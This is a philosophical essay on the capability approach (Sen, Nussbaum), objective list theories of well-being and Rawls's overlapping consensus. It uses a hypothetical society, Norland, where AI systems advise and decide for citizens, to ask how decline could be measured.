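Perhaps no single argument should produce the list. Robeyns (2003), in *Sen's Capability Approach and Gender Inequality*, rejects a definitive list and proposes criteria for choosing capabilities to suit a particular inquiry. She used these criteria to draw up a list for studying gender inequality in Western societies, and a survey of empirical studies then showed women worse off than men on some dimensions and better off on a few others. Researchers could draw up a list for comparing Norland with its past in the same way. Stating the criteria openly lets critics see how a researcher arrived at her list, but it cannot guarantee that the list contains what matters. Two careful researchers with different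 convictions could still produce different lists.

Sen wants the public to choose which capabilities count. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (Sen, 2004), he warns against building a "mausoleum" for a "fixed and final" list. He gives three reasons in *Human Rights and Capabilities* (Sen, 2005). Which capabilities matter, and how much, depends on the purpose of the assessment. Citizens should also have a say in what to include, and they lose it if a theorist settles the list in advance. Finally, pure theory cannot fix a list for all societies and all time, regardless of what their citizens come to understand and value. Sen does not object to lists as such, and has himself named being well nourished, moving about, getting an education and taking part in public life as capabilities that deserve attention.

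Nussbaum calls her list open-ended and has revised it, so she and Sen disagree less than it seems. They still disagree about whether the list applies to a nation that rejects it. Nussbaum argues that it does, since otherwise a country that saw no point in educating girls would do them no wrong. She also doubts that Sen can stop at praising freedom in general, because freedoms conflict. A landlord's freedom to keep a vast estate may prevent land reform that would free many poor people. Sen answered in discussion that freedom is always good in itself, though people can misuse it, as men can misuse their strength. Nussbaum replies that some freedoms are unjust by definition, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race. Her argument is stronger, because anyone who uses capabilities to judge a society has to say which ones matter.

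### What democratic choice takes for granted

Claassen (2011), in *Making Capability Lists*, defends philosophers who write lists. He argues that those who leave the choice to democracy also need some philosophy, including a theory of democracy, because someone must say who may take part and what makes a discussion fair before its result can be called a democratic choice. He also denies that a philosopher's list bypasses democracy, and considers the philosophical position more respectful than the democratic one. Nussbaum's practice fits this defense fairly well, since she offers her list as a basis for persuasion and leaves legislatures and courts to specify it.

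*Democracy, Philosophy, and the Selection of Capabilities* (2017) takes a middle position. It argues that philosophers overestimate how much theory is needed to choose capabilities and would do better to strengthen the democratic processes through which people choose them.

Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that Sen's procedure, in which citizens test their values in discussion, already contains a view of the good life. Sen wants this test because people's values may be adaptive preferences, formed by adjusting to what is available. For example, a woman in a society that bars girls from school may decide that education is worthless. People may also judge badly because of their position, just as the sun and the moon look the same size from the earth. Discussion can correct such errors. But Sen must assume, before citizens have approved the idea in any discussion,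 that critical reflection is good for them and that they have reason to value the capabilities it requires. People who take their values from scripture or a tribal elder live by a different ideal.

Sen might reply that he favors only a formal kind of autonomy, in which people endorse their own desires on reflection, whatever those desires are. Jansson answers that a happy prisoner who thinks he deserves his torture could pass that test. Sen's concern about adaptive preferences suggests he wants a stronger kind of autonomy. Jansson sympathizes with Sen's approach and thinks Sen could admit all this without making it less attractive.

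Suppose Norland holds a referendum on whether the ability to contest public decisions belongs on the list. AI advisers summarize the question, and most Norlanders vote no. If the voters could not follow or question the arguments, they did not engage in the public reasoning Sen has in mind, and their vote does not show that the ability is unimportant. If they could, they were using the very ability they voted to leave out. Anyone who wants citizens to choose the list must therefore also want them to be able to follow and question the arguments about it.

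This gives the grandmother an argument that does not depend on her liking council meetings. It will not persuade her grandson if he would be equally happy for an AI system to choose the list, but he would then have to give up both Sen's democratic method and the objection that Nussbaum's list is undemocratic.

### What the list adds to primary goods

Unlike Rawls's comparison of citizens' political influence, Nussbaum's threshold for political control applies to each person separately, so a whole population can fall below it together. Her list also counts losses outside politics. Norlanders who no longer work have lost a place where people reason together and recognize one another's contributions, even if their incomes have gone up.

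Tomas, the wheelchair user who could not join the basketball league, also does better under this list. It includes play and affiliation, so it matters if he has nowhere to enjoy himself with others or if people humiliate him when he tries. The list does not entitle him to basketball, since Nussbaum thinks it would be ludicrous for society to guarantee everyone even a minimum ability to play the game.

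The list can also account for how secure a capability is. Nussbaum borrows this idea from the philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit and illustrates it with Vasanti, a woman in Gujarat, India, who had left an abusive husband. A loan from her brothers gave her new opportunities, but they could have called it in at any time. A later loan from a women's organization made those opportunities secure. Norlanders may depend on their AI advisers much as Vasanti depended on her brothers. If whoever runs the advisers can withdraw or alter them at will, the citizens' capabilities are insecure, even if the citizens feel safe.

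Capabilities do not capture well what people lose when others make a choice for them, even if it is the choice they would have made themselves. Sen imagines a woman, Natasha, who has decided to go out for the evening when the authorities order her to go out. She does what she would have done anyway, but they have still violated her freedom. Similarly, suppose that a system in Norland assigns a child to the school the parents would have chosen, without asking them. The child's opportunities are as good as before, but the parents can object to how the decision was made. Sen concludes that fair procedures and liberties need their own principles alongside capabilities. Nussbaum includes several such rights in her list, such as political participation, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

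### Where the threshold lies

Nussbaum lets each nation set its own thresholds, within limits, through its constitution, courts and ordinary politics. A threshold should be high enough to make a country try harder, but not so high that no effort could reach it. In *Aspiration and the Capabilities List*, Nussbaum (2015) adds that the right level changes over time. A person with only the elementary schooling that Adam Smith admired in Scotland would now be shut out of most jobs. India's Supreme Court ordered schools to serve a midday meal, and officials periodically update the calories and protein it must contain.

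This flexibility is sensible in a theory of justice but awkward in a baseline. Suppose 70 percent of adults in the grandmother's youth could explain the main reason for an official decision about their household and state an objection to it, but only 30 percent can now. If the threshold requires both abilities, the share of people below it has risen from 30 to 70 percent. If Norland's legislature decides that being able to file an appeal is enough, almost everyone meets it in both periods. The legislators who make that decision may have grown up with the same AI teachers as the grandson.

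Nussbaum provides some protection against this. She says that the parts of education that prepare people for political debate change little over time and always include literacy, numeracy, critical thinking and a cultivated imagination. She has also become warier of local exceptions. She once thought that Germany's history justified its ban on antisemitic speech, although a similar ban would be wrong in the United States. After campaigners in India forced the withdrawal of scholarly books on Hinduism, she concluded that governments and movements would abuse any exception based on history. She now favors a high and nearly uniform threshold for freedom of speech, religion and association.

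A similar argument could support a uniform threshold for understanding and contesting public decisions, since a government that finds scrutiny inconvenient has a motive to lower the threshold. But Nussbaum has not said how well a citizen must understand a decision, or how much help from an adviser is too much.

Even an agreed threshold would be an incomplete baseline. Nussbaum says that no nation fully meets the demands of her list, so Norland probably fell short in the grandmother's day too, and a comparison must consider how many people were below the threshold and by how much. The list also doesn't measure changes above the threshold, so it would show no loss if most people of the grandmother's generation were far above it and her grandson's generation is only just above it.

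## Could an objective list of what is good for people serve as the baseline?

Nussbaum's list covers what people are able to do, but not what they actually do. If every Norlander could follow public decisions but nobody bothered to any more, no capability would be missing. A theory of well-being concerns how well people's lives go for them, which is different from how moral those lives are or how useful they are to others. To judge Norland by its people's well-being, the grandmother needs an account of what is good for them.

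### Pleasure, desire and the list

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, distinguished three kinds of theory, and his classification has become standard. According to hedonism, the best life for someone is the happiest. According to desire theories, it is the life that best fulfils her desires. According to objective list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, rational activity, the development of one's abilities and being a good parent. His examples of bad things include deception, manipulation and the loss of liberty or dignity.

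If Norland's surveys are right, a hedonist should probably call the change an improvement. The usual objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give anyone who plugged in the experience of writing a great novel or bringing about world peace without doing either. Many people would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to do things and not just feel as if they had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* warns against dismissing hedonism so quickly. A hedonist can answer that people get more pleasure from their activities if they believe these matter in themselves, so it is no surprise that they believe it.

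Desire theories also tend to favor the grandson. Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that judging lives by how satisfied people are with them amounts to a "global" desire theory, which counts only desires about one's life as a whole or large parts of it. Parfit found this kind of theory more plausible than one that adds up every desire, and he used an imaginary drug to explain why. The drug gives no pleasure, but it causes a strong craving every morning, and the user never runs out. Adding up fulfilled desires would imply that addiction had improved the user's life. A global theory avoids this conclusion, since most people would prefer not to be addicts.

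But global desires can change too. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, imagines a billionaire who offers to move you to a city you dislike, with friends and a career you don't want, and to give you a pill that will make you want all of them. Your present life is fine, but some of your desires go unfulfilled. If we judge each life by the desires you would have while living it, accepting the offer seems to make you better off. We would be making the same kind of comparison in Norland if we judged the grandmother's life by her desires and the grandson's by his.

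One remedy is to count only the desires people would have if they knew the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an orphan, brought up in a monastery, who turns down work as a cook or gardener because he has no idea what it would be like. The grandson, who has never argued with an official, may be in the same position. However, even if he would want a say in public decisions once he understood them, he doesn't want one now. Giving him a say would fulfil no desire he has, so a strict desire theorist can't count it as a benefit.

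Information may also fail to change what a person wants. Rawls imagined a gifted man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. The man might know he could do important mathematics and still prefer the grass. Anyone who thinks he is wasting his life believes that some things are better for people than others, regardless of what they want.

### Four lists

John Finnis, a philosopher in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, names seven basic goods, which *The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights* (2020) describes as the starting points of all practical deliberation. Fletcher's *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (2013) proposes six. Rice's *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (2013) offers five as examples, and Reichlin's *The Desirability of the Good* (2025) defends another six.

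| | Finnis | Fletcher | Rice | Reichlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship or love | Sociability | Friendship | Loving relationships | Friendship and other affective relationships |
| Knowledge | Knowledge | – | Meaningful knowledge | Knowledge |
| Achievement | – | Achievement | Achievement | Achievement |
| Directing one's own life | Practical reasonableness | – | Autonomy | Autonomy or freedom |
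| Enjoyment | – | Happiness, pleasure | Pleasure | – |
| Beauty | Aesthetic experience | – | – | Aesthetic experience |
| Life or health | Life | – | – | Health |
| Other goods | Play, religion | Self-respect, virtue | – | – |

Reichlin claims that friendship, knowledge and achievement appear on every list, but only friendship appears on all the lists in the table. Finnis has no separate entry for achievement. Fletcher leaves out knowledge, suggesting that when it seems good for someone, she really benefits from achieving her aim of finding something out or from exercising an intellectual virtue. He had not yet tested autonomy, freedom or aesthetic appreciation when he published his list, so those gaps in the table are not rejections.

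The differences between these lists matter in Norland. If people there no longer know how the state sets their taxes, they have lost a good on Rice's list, provided the knowledge was meaningful. On Fletcher's list, they have lost one only if they used to try to find out, or used their minds well in doing so. Natural Law, Natural Rights, and American Constitutionalism's *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory* includes skilled work in the list it attributes to Finnis and his colleagues Germain Grisez and Joseph Boyle, so if people no longer have jobs, the loss would be most obvious on that list.

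### Which things are good for us, and why

Roger Crisp separates two questions that Parfit's classification combines: which things make up a person's well-being (the enumerative question) and why those things do (the explanatory question). Woodard (2012), in *Classifying theories of welfare*, points out that people who agree that pleasure is good for us may still disagree about whether it is good because it is pleasant, because we desire it, or because Dionysus made it so. Fletcher illustrates the same distinction by comparing the Ten Commandments, which list wrong actions, with the theory that actions are wrong because God forbids them.

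Once we separate the questions, hedonism looks much like an objective list with one entry. Fletcher imagines an ascetic who avoids pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul. A hedonist must hold that any pleasure the ascetic feels is still good for him, just as a list theorist might hold that knowledge is. Desire theories mainly answer the explanatory question. To find out which things are good for someone, we have to find out what she wants.

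A baseline for a period of changing values has to answer the explanatory question as well as the enumerative one. Two Norlanders could share a list on which friendship, knowledge and achievement are good for people, even if one thinks they are good because people want them and the other thinks they are good in themselves. But *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) recounts the philosopher Richard Arneson's point that the first person's list is provisional. If people who are thinking clearly stop wanting knowledge, she has to remove it. The two would therefore agree only as long as Norland's values stayed the same.

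### Is the list arbitrary?

Prinzing, in *Explanatory perfectionism*, sets out the standard objection that an objective list is arbitrary. A theorist might include pleasure, knowledge and achievement but leave out virtue and meaning, without giving a reason. Fletcher replies that "all explanation stops somewhere", and that a hedonist can't say much about why pleasure is good for us either. Rice likewise sees no conceptual reason to prefer a theory with one basic good to one with several.

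These are good answers to the complaint that list theorists leave something unexplained, but they don't settle what belongs on the list. A hedonist who accepts without explanation that only pleasure is good at least knows what to count, while someone who accepts six goods in the same way has no rule for deciding whether to add a seventh. The grandmother would like to add taking part in public decisions, and her grandson can reasonably ask why he should accept the addition.

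Fletcher does propose a test, in which we imagine two people with identical goods and then give one of them something extra. If her life now seems to go better for her, the extra thing may belong on the list. We should then check whether an existing item already covers it, and whether we are only responding to its usefulness. For example, two Norlanders might have the same friendships, achievements and pleasures, but only one of them understands how her town spends its money. The grandmother will think that this woman has the better life, but her grandson will regard the woman's understanding as just an unusual hobby. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that every theory of well-being, including hedonism, relies on reflective judgments like these. That is a fair defense of list theories against their rivals, but it will not help the grandmother persuade anyone who judges differently.

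Reichlin offers a stricter rule. A good belongs on the list if it meets five conditions: most people want it most of the time; most people who get it welcome it; the satisfaction lasts; people who have overlooked its benefit can come to appreciate it; and people miss it deeply when they lose it. Health easily qualifies, since people who hardly notice their good health miss it when they fall ill. Reichlin thinks freedom qualifies too, since people discover its value when a democracy fails.

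The last mark works well within one lifetime, because the grandmother misses having a say, but it doesn't work for her grandson, who can't miss what he never had. The first mark causes more trouble. Reichlin treats people's desires as evidence that something is good, not as what makes it good, but he also requires a good to have all five marks. If most people stopped wanting a say in public decisions, having one would no longer qualify as a good, just when the grandmother needed it to. He could reply that "most people" includes people in other countries and earlier generations, which would help unless most of the world stopped wanting a say too.

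Perfectionists derive the items from human nature. On Prinzing's version, health is good for us because we are organisms, close relationships because we are social beings, and the successful pursuit of goals because we are rational agents. This explains why the items belong together, but philosophers disagree about human nature as well. A hedonist can say we are fundamentally subjects of experience, and a desire theorist can say we are fundamentally creatures who want things. Prinzing hopes it will be easier to make progress on what we are than on what is good for us. This seems optimistic, given the trouble Katzer found in deriving Nussbaum's list from reflection on what is human.

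Prinzing mentions deaf parents who don't want their children to have treatment that would let them hear. Such a child may well grow up happy among deaf people and want to stay with them, but critics object that the child will miss important parts of a rich human life. The grandmother could make the same objection about her grandson, who is also happy with the life he grew up in. But the critics' objection implies that deaf adults' lives lack something important, and many of those adults would presumably deny it.

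### What agreement among philosophers is worth

Reichlin answers the charge of arbitrariness partly by arguing that the lists overlap a good deal and that even defenders of rival theories try to make room for goods such as friendship and achievement. Such agreement is strong evidence only if people reached it independently, and these philosophers did not, because they read and answer one another. According to Shea (2022), the mainstream natural law tradition takes its inspiration from Aristotle and Aquinas, and perfectionists also draw on Aristotle. Philosophers are also likely to value knowledge because they study for a living.

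Some of the differences also seem to come from the writers' backgrounds. Religion is on Finnis's list but not on the other three, and the list he shares with Grisez and Boyle includes marriage and harmony with God. Friendship is on all four lists, which is more impressive because a follower of Aquinas and a secular philosopher may disagree about nearly everything that would explain why it is good. This agreement gives some support to the claim that friendship is good, but little to the good the grandmother has in mind, taking part in public decisions, which has no entry on any of the four lists. Surveys of people outside this tradition would be better evidence.

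### Goods that leave a person cold

Even a well-founded list may contain things that a particular person doesn't care about. The philosopher Peter Railton thought that an idea of someone's good would be "intolerably alienated" if it might fail to engage him. Fletcher agrees that some lists deserve this criticism. If the only good things were serving in certain social roles or doing certain kinds of work, we would have to say that people who loathed their roles were doing well. The grandmother's baseline would have this fault if it only counted hours spent on town councils.

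Fletcher's own six goods all involve positive attitudes. Nobody has a friend without feeling affection, or achieves something without aiming at it. Reichlin objects that a person can want her friend to be happy without ever having wanted friendship, so having such attitudes does not show that the good matches her deeper desires. But Fletcher's point still helps in judging decline. If people stopped aiming at anything difficult, their lives would contain less achievement, and their indifference would be part of the loss rather than a reason to stop counting achievement.

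Parfit suggests a compromise. Perhaps it is good for a person to have knowledge and engage in rational activity only if they take pleasure in them, and pleasure in many other things is worth nothing. This avoids alienation but gives a weak baseline. If Norland's schools taught children to be bored by public affairs, not understanding public affairs would no longer be a loss for them.

Arneson (1999), in *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction*, rejects all such conditions. He once defended a desire theory but gave it up, partly because injustice might damage people so badly that they would endorse their stunted desires even with full information and a clear head. He imagines Samantha, who writes an excellent poem but thinks it worthless because of a silly theory of art. He argues that the poem still makes her life better. Samantha also loves someone who loves her in return, although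 she believes, as a Stoic, that attachments make life worse. Reichlin doubts that this case is possible, because someone who in no way endorsed the relationship would not really be in love.

The poem is a stronger example than the grandson's case because Samantha did write a poem, and her reason for dismissing it is poor. People can be wrong about what is good in their own lives, and the grandson may be too, but he hasn't contested anything, and his reason, that AI systems now do it better, is not obviously silly.

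### Overruling people for their own good

If people can be mistaken about their own good, others may sometimes know better. Arneson accepts that this can justify hard paternalism, which means overriding a person's fully voluntary choice for that person's own good. For example, he thinks the state may make a driver wear a seat belt even if the driver knows the risks and refuses. He also defends paternalism on grounds of fairness, because a ban on it mostly serves those who need help least. People who choose badly may gain a great deal from paternalistic laws and tend to be worse off already, while people who choose well gain little from them.

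Arneson also gives reasons for restraint. Laws can't be tailored to each person, and singling out people who choose badly humiliates them. Autonomy is also on his list, so interference always does some harm. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* argues that this last reason is in tension with the rest of his theory. Arneson defines autonomy as pursuing goals one has adopted after reflection, which brings back the personal endorsement he had ruled out as a condition of well-being.

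The criticism seems too strong. Friendship also includes an attitude, and a list can contain friendship without making attitudes a condition of every other good. The real weakness is that autonomy is only one good among several, so large enough gains in the others can outweigh it. This is a problem for the grandmother, who would adopt an objective list in order to criticize Norland. If AI systems choose Norlanders' diets, careers and schools better than Norlanders would, Arneson's argument could support letting the systems overrule them, and her list would then help to justify the way Norland works.

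The paper's own proposal, conditional objectivism, gives each person a limited veto. A good on the list counts toward someone's well-being unless she would reject it after careful reflection, free of misinformation and adaptive preferences. Samantha's silly theory would not justify a veto, but a considered view of life might. To apply this to the grandson, we would have to know whether his AI teachers informed his view of politics or distorted it, and he and his grandmother already disagree about that.

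### A theory of well-being is not a political standard

Arneson gets from an objective list to paternalism by adding the premise that the state should promote people's welfare. Without that premise, the list implies nothing about what anyone may do. Fletcher remarks that even if something would be good for you, others may have no right to foist it on you. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that someone could hold a highly elitist view of the good life and still oppose all paternalism.

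A capability list has some of this restraint built in. Imagine two women of the grandmother's generation who could both have chaired the town council. One did, and the other spent her evenings watching television. They had the same capabilities, and the state owed neither anything more. On an objective list, the second woman's life may have gone worse because it contained less achievement, even though she chose it freely.

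This is a good reason for a state to prefer capabilities when deciding what it owes its citizens, but a weaker one for judging whether a society has declined. If Norlanders kept every ability their grandparents had but gave up reading, making things and arguing with one another, many people would call that a decline, including some who would oppose a law against television. A capability list would show no change, whereas an objective list would show the loss without implying that the government should do anything about it.

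### Norland's losses and gains

A fully objective list passes the test of independence from present attitudes, though versions that require enjoyment or endorsement pass it only in part. The list isn't tied to the past either, because its entries are general. For example, shoeing horses well was an achievement, but its disappearance is no loss if people now achieve other things.

On such a list, Norlanders would have lost knowledge of how the country works, achievement, and perhaps autonomy, but they have gained health and happiness. Fletcher deliberately leaves open how much each good counts and whether a good life needs a minimum of any of them. He also lists only good things, which he regards as half of a theory. The list can therefore show what Norlanders have lost and gained, but not yet whether they are worse off overall. It also doesn't include a rule for combining millions of lives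 into a verdict on a society.

Acceptance is the hardest test for an objective list to pass. A hedonistic utilitarian will say that knowledge is good only for the happiness it brings. The devout Norlander may find that three of the four lists leave out the most important thing in her life. She can accept political control as a capability just by agreeing that citizens should have the opportunity for it. Accepting achievement as an objective good is harder, because she has to agree that a quiet life of prayer, which she chose and would choose again, is worse for her to the extent that she achieved little in it.

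## Can people with opposed values accept the same list for their own reasons?

The devout Norlander could accept political control as a capability, but not achievement as an objective good. Rawls's theory of overlapping consensus is about how such limited agreement could last among people who disagree about how to live.

### More than a truce

Rawls traces the problem to the wars of religion that followed the Reformation. Enemies who cannot defeat each other may settle for a modus vivendi, an arrangement that each side keeps only because it would lose too much by breaking it. If one side later becomes strong enough to impose its faith, it no longer has a reason to keep the arrangement. Thomas Hobbes, writing in a country divided between sects, based his case for obeying the sovereign on people's fear of death. Rawls says that Hobbes did not really think people were so self-interested, but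 saw nothing else they had in common. Rawls believes that citizens have more in common now, after three centuries of democratic thought and practice.

*Notes on Moral Theology*, a survey in the journal Theological Studies, compares the modus vivendi with Catholic writers' approach to toleration before the Second Vatican Council. These writers believed that the state should ideally uphold the Catholic faith, and accepted toleration where circumstances made that impossible. In 1965 the council declared that human dignity requires religious freedom. A Catholic could support the same laws before and after the council, but afterwards she had a reason from her own faith to keep supporting them even if Catholics became a large majority. In an overlapping consensus, people of every major doctrine have reasons of this kind.

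### Principles that belong to no one side

For people with opposed values to accept the same principles for their own reasons, those principles cannot come from any one doctrine. Rawls calls a political conception "freestanding" if people can state and defend it without relying on a comprehensive doctrine. He builds his own from ideas he finds in the public culture of democracies, such as that citizens are free and equal and that society should be a fair system of cooperation. The conception covers only society's basic structure, so citizens can attach it to their different doctrines.

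In *Justice as Fairness: Political, Not Metaphysical*, Rawls describes this as applying toleration "to philosophy itself". He rules out secular as well as religious philosophies as the public basis for justice. Kant's ideal of autonomy and Mill's ideal of individuality are excluded because they are views about how to live that many citizens of a democracy reject. By *Political Liberalism* (2005), Rawls describes the members of a well-ordered society as sharing only a political conception of justice, and no longer their basic moral beliefs.

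The conception is still a moral one. Rawls first works it out independently, rather than as a compromise between existing doctrines, and then asks whether people who hold those doctrines could support it. Hohlfeld (2025), in *Pluralism, Perfectionism and Political Neutrality*, emphasizes that the consensus is a possibility or an ideal. Rawls admits that people often cannot reach it until they change some firmly held beliefs. Surveys and fieldwork are needed to find out whether people do agree.

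### Why Nussbaum leaves people free not to use the list

Nussbaum adopts this model for her ten capabilities, though she hopes for a consensus across nations as well as within them. In *The Capabilities Approach and Ethical Cosmopolitanism* (2007), she says she hopes Catholics, Jews and people of many other outlooks can each see the list as one part of what they believe. She deliberately leaves out details that would divide them. Her own ethical views go well beyond the list. For example, she thinks love of family and friends is essential to a meaningful life, and she criticizes Stoics who would give up such attachments for the sake of humanity. But she thinks even a strict Stoic could accept the ten capabilities.

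Listing capabilities rather than functionings is meant to make agreement easier. A man who prefers smoking and rich food to a long life can agree that everyone should have the opportunity to be healthy, even though he would object if the state aimed to make him healthy. Nussbaum says we do not respect people when we "dragoon" them into living well, even if we are sure we know what living well is.

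Nussbaum makes an exception for children, who must attend school whether they want to or not. Some Amish parents in the United States object to compulsory schooling on religious grounds, and she calls theirs a truly hard case. She would weigh the burden on their religion against the state's interest in the equality of its citizens. The exception is hard to avoid because adults can't choose whether to use an ability unless someone first helped them develop it.

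### Is the list a liberal philosophy of life?

The philosopher Linda Barclay wrote in 2003 that she was not convinced by Nussbaum's claim to be a political liberal in Rawls's sense. The suspicion is that Nussbaum's theory is really a comprehensive liberalism. This is understandable, since a list of what people need for a fully human life looks very much like a view about what makes life good.

Nussbaum replied the same year and restated her position in 2007. She argues that political principles must have some ethical content but need not amount to a whole ethical doctrine. Her argument for the list begins with human dignity and does not require anyone to accept a particular religion or philosophy first. The list also leaves many questions open, including what people should be most loyal to and how a society should treat inequalities above the threshold.

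Paul Formosa and Catriona Mackenzie, whose criticism Hohlfeld discusses, think that appealing to dignity only shifts the disagreement to what dignity means. Nearly everyone accepts the general idea of dignity, but Nussbaum concedes that it is too vague on its own. Her version is specific enough because it includes our neediness, sociability and animal nature. However, a Kantian may think that dignity comes from reason alone, and some religious believers will find her account too centered on human beings.

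Hohlfeld answers that a Christian can accept Nussbaum's account of dignity as a reasonable basis for living with people who do not share her faith, even if she does not believe it is true. He also argues that a richer account can attract more people than a sparse one. Rawls's picture of citizens as free and rational may put off feminists who think it neglects emotion and care, or people for whom ties to the land are part of who they are. Nussbaum's list has room for emotion, care and ties to the land.

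A baseline that assumes less does not always exclude fewer people. But every addition that wins over one group gives another something to reject. Robeyns doubts that a list as long as Nussbaum's could win a consensus, especially if bodily integrity implies a legal right to abortion.

Jessica Begon raises a different problem, that some people cannot value what a capability is for. Nussbaum includes opportunities for sexual satisfaction under bodily integrity. An asexual person may have no use for such opportunities and may not want a "cure", so it is hard to see why she should agree that a dignified life requires them. Hohlfeld thinks the criticism is justified, but that Nussbaum could answer it by no longer treating the functionings behind her list as valuable in themselves.

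The grandson sees nothing valuable in contesting political decisions, but his position differs from that of an asexual person who has no interest in sex. Her lack of interest concerns her own life, whereas public decisions bind everybody, including people who want to contest them. Barclay's charge is also weaker for political control than for sexual satisfaction or reproductive choice, because Rawls's own list includes the political liberties. A critic who thinks political control belongs only to a liberal philosophy of life would have to say much the same about Rawls.

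### Can the list be both right and neutral?

The legal philosopher Iris van Domselaar found a tension between how Nussbaum justifies her list and how she wants citizens to apply it. *Public Reason and the Central Human Capabilities* (2025), an article in the journal Philosophies, sets out her argument and proposes a solution.

Nussbaum thinks her list is right, in the sense that careful reflection supports it whatever people believe. But she leaves thresholds and conflicts between capabilities to public reasoning, which must not favor any comprehensive doctrine. Suppose Norlanders disagree about whether an AI examiner may rule on appeals without offending anyone's dignity. If the majority decides, the answer is objective only in the way a poll result is. If philosophical reflection decides, somebody's doctrine seems to have taken precedence. Van Domselaar concludes that Nussbaum needs a theory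 of moral knowledge, but does not say which one.

The proposed solution uses Colin Bird's distinction between transparent and opaque grounds for belief. A mathematical proof has transparent grounds because anyone with enough training can follow it and look for gaps. A person's conviction about what makes life meaningful can have opaque grounds, such as decades of experience that outsiders cannot examine. People who disagree about whether Kant was right can still see that respect for autonomous agency is fundamental to his ethics and that other rules derive from it. The article therefore holds that people who disagree about a doctrine can agree on how much weight a principle has within it.

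The article then gives two rules for specifying Nussbaum's capabilities. Anyone may add a moral principle, however controversial, if everyone else may add one that carries equal weight in their own doctrine. If two principles contradict each other, one side must persuade the other to revise its principle, or both sides must drop theirs.

The method works well for adequate nourishment, which is part of bodily health on Nussbaum's list. A Kantian wants people to have enough food to think and act for themselves. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, may count the exercise of practical reason among the results that matter. Both can support the same minimum for different reasons.

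It does less well with abortion. The article considers a couple whose contraception failed and who do not want a child, and suggests adoption as a way to preserve both the life of the fetus and the woman's autonomy. But she would still have to go through the pregnancy, and the autonomy she wants may be control over her own body.

In Norland, the rule about contradictions might remove the item in dispute. If one citizen adds the principle that happiness should be as great as possible, and another adds that no amount of happiness can justify a loss of self-government, both would be removed unless somebody gave way. The article admits that participants could keep blocking one another, but replies that sensible people will give way now in return for a concession later. It also accepts people pretending to hold a doctrine in which their favorite principle carries less weight, so that they can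 add more principles. This may be a fair way to bargain, but it looks more like a modus vivendi than agreement on principles that each person has moral reasons to support.

Stark (2009), in *Respecting Human Dignity*, asks how deep an overlapping consensus has to go. People might agree only on the ten capabilities, or also on the ideas behind them, or even on the method for choosing them. Rawls wants agreement at least on the ideal of free and equal citizens. Stark argues that if a consensus must include the justification for the list, Nussbaum cannot use the consensus to justify the list. This is a serious problem for a theory of what the state may force people to do. It matters less for a baseline, because the grandmother and her critics can recognize the same loss without agreeing on why it is a loss.

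### Who counts as reasonable?

Rawls includes only "reasonable" people and doctrines in the consensus. Without some limit like this, a single fanatic could veto any principle. Reasonable people propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others do. They also accept what he calls the burdens of judgment, the ordinary reasons careful people disagree, such as complicated evidence and different life experiences. They therefore do not use state power to suppress other reasonable views.

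The limit can also make the argument circular. If people count as unreasonable because they reject the list, then all reasonable people will accept it, no matter how many people reject it. Hohlfeld's defense of Nussbaum runs this risk when he sets aside libertarian objections. He says libertarians are not reasonable in Rawls's sense because they do not see society as a fair system of cooperation. A libertarian could answer that she does propose fair terms, namely that everyone should leave everyone else alone.

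In *Perfectionism, Reasonableness, and Respect*, Wall (2014) credits Nussbaum with noticing that "reasonable" is ambiguous. It can be a purely ethical term for people who respect others as equals, or it can also require them to reason well. The ethical sense is safer for a consensus because philosophers cannot use it to exclude believers whose faith they think is poorly supported. The Philosophies article sets a stricter standard, under which reasonable citizens treat their opponents as equally good judges of moral questions. A believer who relies on revelation may be unable to do this sincerely. The article also concedes that people who reject systematic moral theory altogether would have to reject the project.

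One can avoid the circle by defining "reasonable" before finding out who rejects the list. If people who are willing to live with others on fair terms still reject a capability, their dissent should count against it. Counting their dissent matters even more for a baseline than for a theory of justice. Rawls was justifying laws, which bind people who disagree with them, and he could not let one fanatic block them all. A judgment that Norland has declined forces nobody to do anything, so there is less excuse to ignore dissenters.

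### Four Norlanders and ten capabilities

Suppose the devout Norlander is a nun called Agnes, who has vowed obedience to her abbess. Henrik is a hedonistic utilitarian. Ruth is a secular liberal who believes that people should live by their own judgment. Viktor is an engineer who thinks AI systems make better decisions than people and is glad to let them decide for him. All four are willing to live with the others on fair terms. The table shows what each might say about Nussbaum's list.

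| | Agnes | Henrik | Ruth | Viktor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life; bodily health | Yes: life is a gift from God | Yes: illness hurts, and death ends all pleasure | Yes: people need both to live as they choose | Yes: AI medicine can provide more of both |
| Bodily integrity | Safety, yes; reproductive choice, no | Yes: assault and fear cause misery | Yes: each person's body is her own | Yes: nobody should need to live in fear |
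| Senses, imagination and thought | Yes: they include freedom of worship | Yes: art and learning give pleasure | Yes: people need them to form their own views | Yes: people need them to enjoy their free time |
| Emotions; affiliation | Yes: God commands love of one's neighbor | Yes: loneliness is painful | Yes: relationships should be free and equal | Yes: but some of the company could be artificial |
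| Practical reason | Yes: a vow requires understanding | Yes, if it makes people happier | Yes, for its own sake | Yes: people must decide what to delegate |
| Other species; play | Yes: creation deserves care, and even nuns rest | Yes: animals feel pleasure too | Yes, as options | Yes: AI leaves more time for both |
| Control over one's environment | Yes: it protects her convent from the state | Yes, if it makes people happier | Yes, for its own sake | Only as a power to take decisions back |

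Agnes's case shows why it matters that Nussbaum lists capabilities rather than functionings. Agnes owns nothing, will never marry and does what her abbess tells her, so she would look deprived on a list of functionings. She can accept most of a list of capabilities, and can even give a religious reason for valuing practical reason. She can argue that her vow is worth something because she understood what she was giving up and could have refused, and her order made her wait several years before she took it. A stricter believer, who thinks that questioning authority is a temptation, would not accept this argument.

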